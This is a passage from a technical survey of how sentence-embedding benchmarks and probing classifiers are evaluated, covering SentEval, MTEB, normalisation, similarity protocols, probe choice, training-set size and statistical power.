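| Encoder | Dimensions | MR | CR | TREC | SICK-E | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 300 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 70.5 |
| BOREP | 4,096 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 72.4 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
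| InferSent | 4,096 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 88.4 | 79.5 | 68.9 |

On TREC, InferSent scores 9.3 points higher than averaged GloVe vectors, but BOREP gains 7.3 of those points with a random matrix. Over ten tasks, InferSent beats the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average, while SkipThought scores 0.4 points below the best random encoder. These averages slightly favour the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela take the best of three random encoders on each task and tuned their settings for each task separately, although choosing one group of settings for all tasks gave similar results. SkipThought also uses older word vectors.

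The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. If BOREP averages the projected words, its embedding is simply the matrix W times the ordinary average a, and any weights v that a classifier puts on it are equivalent to weights on a:

v·(Wa) = (Wᵀv)·a

The classifier then has 4,096 weights per class but can draw only the boundaries it could already draw with 300. Any improvement must come from the penalty and the optimiser behaving differently, or from a non-linear step. BOREP can include two such steps, max pooling and a function that sets negative values to zero. With max pooling, the larger embedding records more about which words occurred, so some of the "unfair advantage" comes from this extra information.

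The probing tasks support this reading. Wieting and Kiela ran them with logistic regression:

| Task | Averaged GloVe (300) | BOREP (4,096) | InferSent (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WC | 87.5 | 97.1 | 93.5 |
| TopConst | 62.7 | 71.3 | 78.2 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| SubjNum | 78.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| BShift | 50.0 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
| CoordInv | 53.8 | 54.1 | 65.8 |

BOREP closes most of the gap between averaged word embeddings and InferSent on Tense, and about half of it on TopConst and SubjNum. It gains nothing on BShift and almost nothing on CoordInv, because it ignores word order no matter how large it is. Comparisons between small and large encoders are therefore least trustworthy on tasks that can largely be solved from the words alone.

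Adding dimensions does not always improve scores. When Wieting and Kiela enlarged their random encoders to 24,576 dimensions, the echo state network rose to 92.2% on TREC, above InferSent. But another of the random encoders, BOREP, seemed to start overfitting on STS-B and SICK-E at the largest sizes.

A difference in embedding size can make a comparison unfair, depending on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants the best classifier for product reviews can choose the larger embedding and accept the extra storage. A researcher who claims that a new training method produces better embeddings has to show that a longer vector alone would not have given the same improvement.

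### Normalisation

The similarity tasks have no classifier that could adapt to an encoder's vectors, so the scale and position of the vectors matter more. For example, two sentences with the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, because both have a large first number. If the first number is about 10 for every sentence, it doesn't help distinguish their meanings. Subtracting the average embedding, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

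Eger and colleagues applied this kind of correction to nine encoders on STS-B. They subtracted the mean from each dimension, divided by the standard deviation, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They then measured the Pearson correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings:

| Encoder | As produced | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe, 300 dimensions | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Averaged word2vec, 300 dimensions | 0.56 | 0.65 |
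| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The gap between the best and worst of the nine shrank from 29 points to 9, and Sent2Vec replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder at the top. The problem remained with Spearman correlation, under which GloVe rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

Most of GloVe's apparent weakness on this task thus came from where its vectors lie, which a few lines of code can change. But the correction requires a set of sentences for estimating the means and standard deviations. Eger and colleagues used the test sentences, without their ratings. A search engine that receives one query at a time would have to estimate these values from other text, and the improvement might be smaller.

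A trained classifier can correct for a shift with its bias and for a change of scale with its weights, so normalisation should matter less on the classification tasks. Eger and colleagues found that most encoders still benefited on these tasks. The gains were usually much smaller, but they were large enough to change the ranking of word2vec with 800 dimensions, Sent2Vec and the Universal Sentence Encoder. SentEval does not normalise embeddings for these tasks, which in effect favours encoders that need no correction.

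### The similarity protocol

Papers that used SentEval did not all score their encoders the same way. In *SimCSE*, Gao and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that trains an encoder to recognise two slightly different embeddings of the same sentence, produced by random dropout. When they tried to compare it with earlier encoders on the seven similarity tasks, they found three differences in scoring. Some papers used SentEval's trained model for STS-B and SICK-R, but most used the plain cosine. Some reported Pearson correlation and others Spearman. Some computed one correlation over all the pairs in a year's STS task, while others averaged the correlations of its subsets, with or without weights.

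Gao and colleagues list ten papers, including their own, that use six different combinations of evaluation settings. Most of the papers did not state how they aggregated the subsets, so Gao and colleagues had to work it out by reading code and reproducing scores. The BERT-flow paper claimed to use the same setting as Reimers and Gurevych did for Sentence-BERT, but it used a weighted average, whereas they had pooled the pairs.

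Pooling can lower a score considerably. Suppose two subsets each have three pairs with human ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The cosines are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one subset and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. The cosines order the pairs perfectly within each subset, so the average Spearman correlation is 1. The correlation for the six pooled pairs is only 0.48, because every pair in the second subset has a higher cosine than every pair in the first.

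Gao and colleagues measured the effect on real encoders. BERT-whitening transforms BERT's embeddings so that they spread evenly in all directions. When it was fitted to the sentences of the test datasets, its average score was 64.26 with pooling and 69.19 with weighted averages. On the 2012 task alone, the difference was more than 20 points. Sentence-BERT's score fell from 74.85 with pooling to 73.55 with weighted averages. Its lead over BERT-whitening is 10.6 points under the first protocol and 4.4 under the second. Subtracting the published scores gives a lead of 5.7 points, which does not match either protocol.

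*SimCSE* uses the plain cosine, Spearman correlation and pooled test subsets, partly because pooling mixes topics as a real application would, and it calls on others to adopt a single setting. Some did, including *RankCSE* (2023), a method for training sentence encoders that also uses the plain cosine and Spearman correlation. For the classification tasks, *RankCSE* trains logistic regression on frozen embeddings.

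This protocol also leaves open how to choose which version of the encoder to keep during training. Both papers describe their similarity experiments as fully unsupervised, yet both made this choice using STS-B's development set, which has human ratings. A method that didn't use these ratings would be at a disadvantage under the same scoring rules.

### The case for keeping a standard

A shared default is still useful despite these problems. Eger and colleagues found the effect of embedding size by running SentEval with its default settings, as did Wieting and Kiela in their study of random encoders. Kiela also co-wrote SentEval. The defaults kept the classifier and its tuning the same while the researchers changed the encoder's size. Within one study, the default removes many possible causes of a difference in scores, and researchers can then control the others.

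The critics propose standards of their own. Eger and colleagues recommend comparing embeddings of equal size, tuning normalisation for each encoder and task, and reporting results from at least two classifiers, logistic regression and an MLP. Wieting and Kiela recommend keeping the classifier, hyperparameters, word vectors and embedding size the same, and using a random encoder of the same size as a baseline. These rules work only if everyone follows them, and they would add to the shared procedure rather than replace it.

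They also have drawbacks. Training every encoder again at a common size often takes too much computation, as Wieting and Kiela acknowledge. A random projection takes little computation but can lower scores. When they projected InferSent from 4,096 to 24,576 dimensions, its correlation on SICK-R fell from 88.5 to 79.5. Tuning normalisation requires validation data, which the STS tasks from 2012 to 2016 do not have. Using two classifiers can produce two different rankings.

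The random baseline is the easiest of these remedies to adopt because it doesn't require retraining existing encoders. It also answers the objection about size. If a 4,096-dimensional encoder beats a random encoder with the same number of dimensions and the same word vectors, vector length cannot explain the difference.

Eger and colleagues' advice on similarity has been followed less. They recommended a trained similarity function in place of plain cosine, and mean squared error as an alternative to correlation. *SimCSE* and the benchmarks that followed kept plain cosine and correlation. A practical argument for cosine is that search engines often use it to compare embeddings directly, without a trained similarity function. If GloVe's vectors give poor cosines without correction, users will see that weakness too.

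### MTEB takes over downstream evaluation

MTEB, the benchmark that replaced SentEval for most downstream comparisons, was motivated by the same complaint. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) write that differences in preprocessing and hyperparameters make it unclear whether an improvement comes only from "a favorable evaluation pipeline". They add that SentEval lacks retrieval and clustering tasks, which compare embeddings directly, and does not easily support transformer models.

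MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, started with 58 datasets in eight types of task. For classification, it trains logistic regression for at most 100 iterations. For similarity, its main score is the Spearman correlation of plain cosines, which *SimCSE* had also used. In the original comparison of more than 30 models, no model was best at every type of task. BERT again scored below averaged GloVe vectors on similarity and only half as high on retrieval, but it beat them on classification (61.7 against 57.3).

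MTEB does not equalise embedding size. The models in the original comparison produce embeddings of 1.2 to 16.4 kilobytes per text, or 300 to about 4,100 dimensions at four bytes per number. This is nearly the same range as in SentEval's first results. The benchmark records each model's embedding size so that readers can consider it, but its ranking does not adjust for it.

In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to more than 500 tasks and 250 languages. They also made a shorter English version by repeatedly removing the task whose scores were easiest to predict from scores on the other tasks. This version has about 40 tasks instead of 56, and a seven-billion-parameter model can complete it in about three hours on one graphics processor.

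The new version of MTEB ranks models much like the old one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but three small English models do worse on it. Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is because they removed MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two datasets these models had been trained on. Comparing MTEB scores therefore requires knowing which version they came from, and part of the old scores probably reflected familiarity with the test material.

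### Reproducibility in practice

According to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's maintainers had difficulty reproducing scores reported by model developers, mostly because models differ in the input they need and the output they produce. Only some models normalise their embeddings. The E5 models need the word "query" or "passage" in front of the text. Other models need a different instruction for each type of task, or an instruction for search queries but not for documents. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until the maintainers added support for such prefixes.

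Omitting the prefix for every model would have been uniform, but it would have understated the performance of models trained with one. MTEB now keeps a reference implementation of each model that includes these details. Its leaderboard now takes scores from a central collection of results that other contributors can review, rather than from the developers' own web pages.

Chung and colleagues track versions of the task's evaluation procedure, the dataset, the model and the benchmark's code. They also fix random seeds so that a classifier trained twice on the same embeddings gives the same score. This makes a score repeatable, but a single seed does not show how much the score would vary across seeds. Users of a commercial model behind an online interface have to trust that the company has not changed it. The maintainers admit that they sometimes broke compatibility in minor releases and bug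 fixes, where users expect results to stay the same, and that this caused confusion.

No evaluation procedure can remove differences in what the models were trained on. MTEB therefore publishes a "zero-shot score" for each model, defined as

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_train is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model was trained on, and n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark. A model that was trained on two of 40 would have a score of 0.95. At first the leaderboard displayed only models with a perfect score or unknown training data. Users objected that this punished developers who were honest about their data, and the maintainers dropped the rule.

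The newest benchmark in the family, *MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026), covers video and does not treat all models identically. El Assadi and colleagues train logistic regression on frozen embeddings with eight examples per class and allow no tuning of layers or pooling, but they let each model sample video in the way it was designed to. Some models receive two frames per second, up to 64 frames, while others receive exactly eight frames from the whole clip. They argue that a single setting would give half of the models input unlike their training data. They also track versions separately for each subset of a dataset, and they leave the zero-shot score blank for models whose developers do not disclose their training data in enough detail.

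MTEB is a maintained successor to SentEval's downstream tasks, but none of its original eight task types tests for linguistic properties such as tense or tree depth. SentEval's ten probing tasks thus have no maintained successor, and recent probing papers choose their own setups.

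## How much do results change with the classifier and the amount of training data?

Conneau and colleagues published their probing results twice, once with an MLP probe and once with logistic regression. The embeddings, sentences and labels are the same in both versions, so any difference comes from the probe. For word content (WC) they used logistic regression both times, which leaves nine tasks to compare.

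In two cases, the choice of probe changes the conclusion. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Encoder | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMO | Untrained BiLSTM, max pooling | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| SOMO | The same BiLSTM after English–French training | 73.2 | 69.9 |
| SentLen | Averaged fastText vectors | 66.6 | 54.8 |
| SentLen | BiLSTM with SkipThought training, max pooling | 66.0 | 59.6 |

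On SOMO, which tests whether a probe can detect a replaced word, the encoder trained on translation scores about the same as the untrained one with an MLP, but 3.1 points lower with logistic regression. The standard error of one score on 10,000 test sentences is less than half a point, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training may leave the information in the embedding but store it in a form that is harder to extract with a linear function, which would explain both results. Other training objectives show the same pattern. With logistic regression, six of the seven trained encoders score below the untrained one on SOMO, and the auto-encoder ties with it.

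On sentence length, the averaged vectors trail SkipThought by 4.8 points with logistic regression but lead by 0.6 points with an MLP, though that lead could be chance. This is probably because longer sentences have shorter average vectors, so much of the information about length lies in the vector's distance from zero. In one dimension, short sentences might have values near 0.8 or −0.8, and long ones near 0.1 or −0.1. A linear classifier has only one cut-off between two classes, so it cannot put 0.8 and −0.8 on one side and 0.1 and −0.1 on the other. An MLP with two hidden units can, because it can use two cut-offs.

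Logistic regression still reaches 54.8% on this task, so the averages must also contain clues to length that a linear classifier can use. One likely clue is the full stop. Most sentences contain exactly one, and its vector makes up 1/N of the average of N tokens, so its contribution shrinks as the sentence gets longer.

### How far the two probes agree

Conneau and colleagues consider the two sets of results similar, and infer that a linear probe can extract most of the properties. Their published scores allow a check. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the MLP and logistic regression scores of the eight max-pooling BiLSTMs:

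| Task | Correlation between the two probes |
|---|---|
| SentLen | 1.00 |
| SubjNum | 0.99 |
| ObjNum | 0.98 |
| TopConst | 0.96 |
| TreeDepth | 0.95 |
| CoordInv | 0.92 |
| Tense | 0.86 |
| BShift | 0.83 |
| SOMO | 0.56 |

The logistic regression and MLP probes rank these encoders almost identically on most tasks. SOMO is the exception, partly because seven of the eight encoders have almost the same MLP score. With logistic regression, those seven range from 68.6% to 73.0%.

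A large gain from using an MLP instead of logistic regression shows that the encoder stores a property non-linearly, but not that the property is linguistically subtle. Conneau and colleagues also observe that, for the French translation encoder, the MLP gains more than three points on TreeDepth, SOMO and CoordInv, which they describe as arguably the tasks that need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. But for the averaged word vectors and the untrained BiLSTM, the largest gains are on sentence length (11.8 and 7.1 points), a task that only requires counting.

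In a few cases the MLP does worse than logistic regression. For the untrained BiLSTM with last-state pooling, the MLP scores 49.8% on BShift and logistic regression scores 52.2%. An MLP can closely approximate a logistic regression that chooses between two classes, so a gap of this size suggests that training missed a solution the MLP could represent. For the untrained convolutional network, eight of the nine scores are identical for both probes to the first decimal place, which happens with no other encoder. This looks like a mistake, and the figures may have been copied from one table into the other.

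### Four classifiers and six training sizes

The two published tables cover only two classifiers and one training size, 100,000 sentences. In their 2020 study of probing in low-resource languages, Eger and colleagues varied both. They first worked in English, with seven encoders:

- averaged fastText vectors
- a concatenation of the average, maximum and minimum of the same vectors
- a random LSTM
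- InferSent
- QuickThought, which recasts SkipThought's training as a classification problem
- LASER, which comes from a translation model for many languages
- BERT, averaged over the tokens in its last layer

They used six of SentEval's tasks (SentLen, WC, BShift, TreeDepth, TopConst and SubjNum) and three others. In the first of these three, which they took from an earlier study of Polish and English, the probe predicts whether a sentence contains a passive construction. They added the other two themselves. In one, the probe predicts whether subject and verb agree, after a program has replaced the verb form in half of the sentences. In the other, it estimates the distance between subject and verb.

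The classifiers were logistic regression, an MLP, Naive Bayes and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The training sets had 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 or 100,000 sentences, and the test set always had 10,000. The 24 combinations of classifier and training size gave 1,512 scores across all tasks and encoders.

Eger and colleagues wanted to know whether the encoders keep their relative positions when these choices change. For a classifier c and two training sizes s and t, they defined the similarity of the results as

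sim_c(s, t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ρ(cᵢ(s), cᵢ(t))

Here cᵢ(s) is the list of the seven encoders' scores on task i after training on s sentences, ρ is the correlation between two such lists, and n = 9 is the number of tasks. The formula gives the average, over the nine tasks, of the correlation between the encoders' scores at the two training sizes.

Suppose three encoders score 60, 70 and 80 with 2,000 training sentences, and 75, 72 and 85 with 100,000. All three have improved, but the first has overtaken the second, so the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. If all three had gained ten points, the correlation would have been 1.

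With the same classifier, the Pearson correlation between results at two training-set sizes averaged 0.84 for the MLP, 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.85 for the random forest and 0.67 for Naive Bayes. The lowest correlation for any pair of sizes was 0.42 for the MLP and 0.50 for logistic regression.

A version of the formula with two classifiers compares the scores from one with the scores from the other. These are the averages over all combinations of sizes, and the lowest value for any combination:

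| Classifiers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| MLP and logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and Naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP and Naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and Naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Switching between logistic regression and an MLP adds little to the disagreement that changing the training size already causes. Naive Bayes is the outlier, and it reached acceptable agreement with logistic regression only at 100,000 sentences. It assumes that features are independent, which suits the output of a neural network poorly, and it was the only classifier that Eger and colleagues did not tune. Its low agreement is therefore a reason not to use it as a probe, but only weak evidence that sensible probes disagree.

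Eger and colleagues also set correlations with a p-value above 0.2 to zero before averaging. With seven encoders, this affects every correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55. An average of 0.20 could therefore mean that two tasks have a correlation of 0.9 and the other seven count as zero. The threshold is also lenient, since about one in five correlations between unrelated sets of scores would pass it. The usual 5% level would require a correlation of about 0.75.

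### Is 10,000 sentences better than 100,000?

Averaged over the other sizes, the results were least stable for 2,000 and 100,000 sentences and most stable for 10,000 and 20,000, with every classifier. SentEval's standard size of 100,000 therefore seems a bad choice.

But 2,000 and 100,000 are also the two ends of the range. If rankings change gradually as the training set grows, the rankings at a middle size will be more like those at the other sizes than the rankings at either end are, regardless of the quality of the results. The six sizes fit this explanation exactly. On a logarithmic scale, 10,000 and 20,000 have the smallest average distance to the other sizes, and 2,000 and 100,000 have the largest. If the study had continued to a million sentences, the rankings at 100,000 might have looked much more stable.

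Eger and colleagues also looked for the best combination of classifier and training set size. For each task, they found the ranking of the seven encoders that agreed best with the rankings from all the combinations. They then scored each combination by adding up its Spearman correlations with these consensus rankings across the nine tasks, counting only correlations of at least 0.75, so the maximum score is 9.

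| Classifier | Training sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 7.6 |
| Logistic regression | 20,000 | 7.3 |
| Random forest | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| MLP | 20,000 | 7.0 |
| MLP | 30,000 | 7.0 |
| MLP | 10,000 | 6.9 |

Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest, though by a small margin. The random forest did well with 100,000 sentences, so large training sets are not unstable in general. The score also depends on which combinations of classifier and training size are included in the vote. Logistic regression and the MLP tend to produce similar rankings, so including both shifts the consensus towards those rankings.

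Eger and colleagues warn that their region of stability is not a "region of truth", because a typical ranking can still be wrong. A probe trained on few sentences may not learn to read a property that is present in a large embedding, which is the reason Conneau and colleagues gave for using large training sets. But a strong probe trained on many sentences may learn the task by itself instead of reading the property from the embedding. Agreement among settings doesn't show which problem is present. Someone who wants a typical ranking of encoders can still get one with a tenth of SentEval's training data, though with only seven encoders tested, it is uncertain how far this extends to others.

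### Probing in other languages

A training set of 10,000 sentences is also more realistic for languages with few annotated texts or poor parsers. Eger and colleagues used logistic regression and roughly this many sentences to probe encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They took grammatical labels from existing annotated collections because automatic parsers were unreliable or, for Georgian, unavailable. They ran TreeDepth and TopConst only in English, and Georgian also lacked the data for subject number and subject–verb distance. For word content, they reduced the number of target words from 1,000 to 30.

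Results from English mostly did not carry over to the other languages. For each task, Eger and colleagues correlated the seven encoders' scores in one language with their scores in another. Many correlations between English and the other languages were zero, and for subject–verb agreement, the correlation between Turkish and English was negative. Only BShift had positive correlations between all the languages. Turkish, Russian and Georgian agreed more with one another than with English, which they attribute to English having little inflection and a fixed word order.

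The relation between probing scores and downstream performance also varied by language. The downstream tasks were sentiment analysis, question classification (TREC), and finding sentences that argue for or against a claim. Scores on subject–verb agreement correlated positively with sentiment and TREC in every language except English. Across all 12 combinations of language and downstream task, subject–verb agreement had seven positive correlations, more than any other probing task, and SentEval does not include it. Şahin and colleagues had earlier reported that several word-level probing tasks correlate with downstream performance in languages whose words take many forms. Eger and colleagues found little such systematic relation for sentences.

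Differences in the data could explain part of the mismatch between the English and Turkish results. The English tasks had classes of equal size, but the Turkish ones often did not, with ratios of 5:1 for subject number and 6:1 for passive constructions. In English, these were the two tasks where such imbalance typically removed the correlation with results from balanced data, so the lack of correlation between Turkish and English on them is only weak evidence that the languages differ. The Turkish data for subject–verb distance had only 1,642 sentences in total.

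Some of the encoders also differed, because Eger and colleagues trained a separate InferSent for each language on machine-translated inference data. When they tested the translation service on other text, its word overlap with a reference translation was 0.27 for Georgian, 0.47 for Russian and 0.49 for Turkish. A poor result for the Georgian InferSent could therefore come from poorly translated training data.

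Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), whose *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings* supplied the task on passive constructions, reached the opposite conclusion for Polish. They adapted SentEval's tasks to Polish and English, dropped BShift because word order may matter less in Polish, and added tasks on passive constructions and sentence type. In the *SCWAD probing data* of the Institute of Computer Science, Polish Academy of Sciences, the sentence types are questions, commands and everything else, so "Get out of here!" is a command, but "What a liar!" is grouped with statements.

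Eger and colleagues say the Polish study found that encoders store mostly the same linguistic information in the two languages. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska report that, apart from embeddings taken from a syntactic parser, LASER retained linguistic information best.

Eger and colleagues call their result "more intuitively plausible", since a good encoder should store what matters in its language. That expectation is reasonable, but the Polish study is better designed for comparing languages. Its sentences came from a parallel corpus, in which every English sentence has a Polish translation, and both languages had 75,000 training sentences per task. The distance between the languages is also a doubtful explanation for the disagreement, because Polish and Russian are both Slavic languages with rich inflection and fairly free word order, yet only the Russian results diverged from the English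 ones. The two studies also used different encoders and tasks, so neither result rules out the other.

X-Probe, which rebuilt the tasks from Wikipedia for several languages, cannot settle the matter because its encoders were mapped from English. Ravishankar and colleagues trained an encoder similar to InferSent on English, then used parallel text to map it to Russian, French, German and Spanish. They kept SentEval's 100,000 training sentences. The Russian scores were low, and they suspected that the causes were the method for aligning word vectors across languages and the distance between Russian and English. A low score in this design can come from the mapping, even if an encoder trained on Russian would do well.

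### How many sentences does a comparison need?

Stable rankings also require enough test sentences to distinguish a real difference from chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), using four SentEval tasks: Tense, BShift, CoordInv and SentLen. They drew subsets of increasing size, each split 4:1:1 into training, validation and test sentences. The embeddings came from a multilingual BERT, Sentence-BERT, averaged GloVe vectors and InferSent.

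To compare two probes, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If b sentences are right only for the first probe and c only for the second, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Take 1,000 test sentences. With b = 60 and c = 40, the first probe is two percentage points better and χ² is 4, which is significant. With b = 110 and c = 90, it is also two points better, but χ² is only 2. The same gap is weaker evidence if the probes disagree more often.

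The power of a comparison is the probability that the test detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimated power by repeatedly sampling test sentences and counting how often the result was significant, using probes with several random seeds. The table shows the gap they measured with the largest subset:

| Task | Comparison | Gap in points | Test sentences for a power of 0.8 |
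|---|---|---|---|
| BShift | BERT against a damaged BERT | 14.9 | 256 |
| SentLen | Logistic regression against MLP, both on BERT | 2.5 | 3,072 |
| Tense | BERT against averaged GloVe | 3.2 | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| BShift | Logistic regression against MLP, both on BERT | 1.3 | More than 16,384 |

Zhu and colleagues produced the damaged BERT by training BERT for 200 steps on text with scrambled tokens. The resulting difference is so large that detecting it hardly requires a big dataset. In contrast, the two probes differ so little on BShift that Zhu and colleagues conclude they are in effect the same.

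That conclusion may be too strong. If the probes disagreed on a fifth of the sentences, a consistent gap of 1.3 points over 16,384 sentences would be almost four standard errors and easy to detect. A more likely explanation is that the gap varied between training runs. The published figure would not show a change in direction because it averages only the size of the gap.

A standard approximation turns these results into a rule of thumb for SentEval. If two probes disagree on a share q of M test sentences, the smallest gap that McNemar's test detects with a power of 0.8 is about

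2.8 × √(q / M)

If two encoders disagree on 15% of sentences, the smallest detectable difference is 3.4 points with 1,024 test sentences, 1.7 with 4,096 and 1.1 with SentEval's 10,000. The first two figures fit the table's comparison of BERT and GloVe. SentEval's probing tasks can therefore separate encoders that differ by somewhat more than a point, but they cannot rank the seven encoders whose MLP scores on SOMO are within 0.4 points of one another.

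The simulation enlarged the training and test sets together, so it does not isolate the effect of training size. A gain in power can come from better-trained probes, more test sentences, or both.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for planning a new dataset. A researcher runs a small pilot study, measures the gap between two probes, and calculates the number of training sentences n from a theoretical guarantee about accuracy on new data:

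n = 2 log(2F / δ) / (gap / 2)²

F is the number of different probes that the training could produce, and δ, set here to 10⁻⁸, is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For the damaged BERT, the recommended number of training sentences is 22,263, based on a pilot gap of 13.1 points.

The recommended amounts of training data are based on a miscount of F, the number of possible probes. A probe on BERT has 769 weights, including the bias, and each weight takes 32 bits, so it has 2³² possible values. Zhu and colleagues calculate F as 2³² × 769, but three weights with two possible values each, for example, allow 2³ = 8 probes, not 2 × 3 = 6. The correct F is 2 to the power of 32 × 769, which raises the recommendation to about eight million sentences, although their own simulation shows that 1,024 are enough.

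The formula is also very sensitive to the pilot study. For BERT against GloVe, pilots of different sizes gave recommendations ranging from 158,315 to 4.6 million sentences, because the recommended number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two, which is hard to measure accurately in a small pilot. The power simulations do not depend on this formula.

### Two linear probes on the same model

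A classifier's name leaves many choices unspecified. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but an appendix tests the same designs on public datasets. There, a linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from an earlier study had 0.944. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

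The earlier figures come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Both teams probed the language model Gemma 2 9B, using hidden states from about the same depth. Both used linear probes, so the gap cannot be due to a hidden layer in one of the probes.

The datasets match less neatly. Kramár and colleagues write that they selected 12 of the earlier study's datasets, but their table of results lists nine, and there the median for logistic regression is 0.951 instead of 0.944. On these nine, the results are:

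| Dataset | Logistic regression | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Deontology | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Short description | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| News: technology | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News: entertainment | 0.95 | 0.97 |

On matched datasets, the gap between the two probes comes entirely from questions of ethics and truth. They perform equally well on news topics and text length.

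This pattern suggests that the probe's input matters. Kantamneni and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token, which the model computes after processing the whole text. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. Many words in an article about technology indicate the topic, so averaging preserves it. Whether an action is just depends on how the parts of its description relate to each other, and the model computes the hidden states of early tokens without access to the text that follows.

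Kantamneni and colleagues trained on up to 1,024 examples per dataset and chose the regularisation penalty from ten values, from very weak to very strong. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many parameters.

One of their own results supports this explanation. They trained each probe with 100 random seeds, and the linear probe's best seed was 0.014 better than its median, the largest such gain of any design. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so the starting weights should not matter once training has reached it. It is plausible that training stopped too early, because they list 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. Their optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could have moved by only about 0.1 in total.

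The two results therefore do not measure how much linearly readable information the model contains, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from token choice and how much from training. The choice of baseline also changes how good other probes look. The best probe on the nine datasets, which uses attention to weight the tokens, has a median of 0.983. It leads the linear probe by 0.17 but logistic regression by only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues use logistic regression as their reference for linear methods, which is the fairer choice.

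Learning rates had an even larger effect in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), a study of probes that detect toxic requests from a language model's hidden states. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 combinations of settings and scored each by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a probe finds most toxic requests with few false alarms. Scores for the two simpler designs ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9, depending mainly on the learning rate. The largest design, with 35 million parameters, was less sensitive to the settings, scoring between about 0.75 and 0.90.

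Logistic regression does well with enough tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues compared it with four other methods, including an MLP, on 113 datasets, trying ten settings for each method. Logistic regression scored highest on more datasets than any other method. SentEval's default search is narrower and tries four penalty strengths with a fixed optimiser. An encoder whose embeddings need a different learning rate gets a lower score, and readers cannot tell from the reported accuracy whether the learning rate is the cause or the embeddings lack the information.

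## Does high accuracy reflect the embedding or the probe?

An encoder that only copies the words of each sentence, in order, into a long vector computes nothing about grammar. But a large neural network with enough labelled sentences could still learn to predict tense from these vectors, because it could work out the relevant grammar from the labels. More generally, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, if a representation loses nothing of its input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A high score may therefore reflect what the encoder computed or what the probe learned from 100,000 labelled sentences.

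Real encoders preserve a good deal of their input. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small MLP probes to predict a neighbouring word from BERT's vector for one word, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layer for each position, the probes predicted the next word with 62% accuracy, the previous word with 51%, and words three positions away with 15%.

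Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers who claim to find linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that none of the usual baselines lets them do so. SentEval's probes are even more vulnerable, because their input is meant to represent the whole sentence. A probe on Wieting and Kiela's random projection, for example, identified the target word in 97% of sentences.

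### Simple probes and strong probes

The argument for simple probes is that they test how accessible information is in the embedding. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so if it predicts tense well, the encoder must already have done most of the processing needed to identify tense. The result is also relevant to applications, since SentEval's default downstream classifier is linear too.

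The argument for MLP probes is that an encoder may store a property in a non-linear form. A linear probe would then miss it and make the embedding look less informative than it is.

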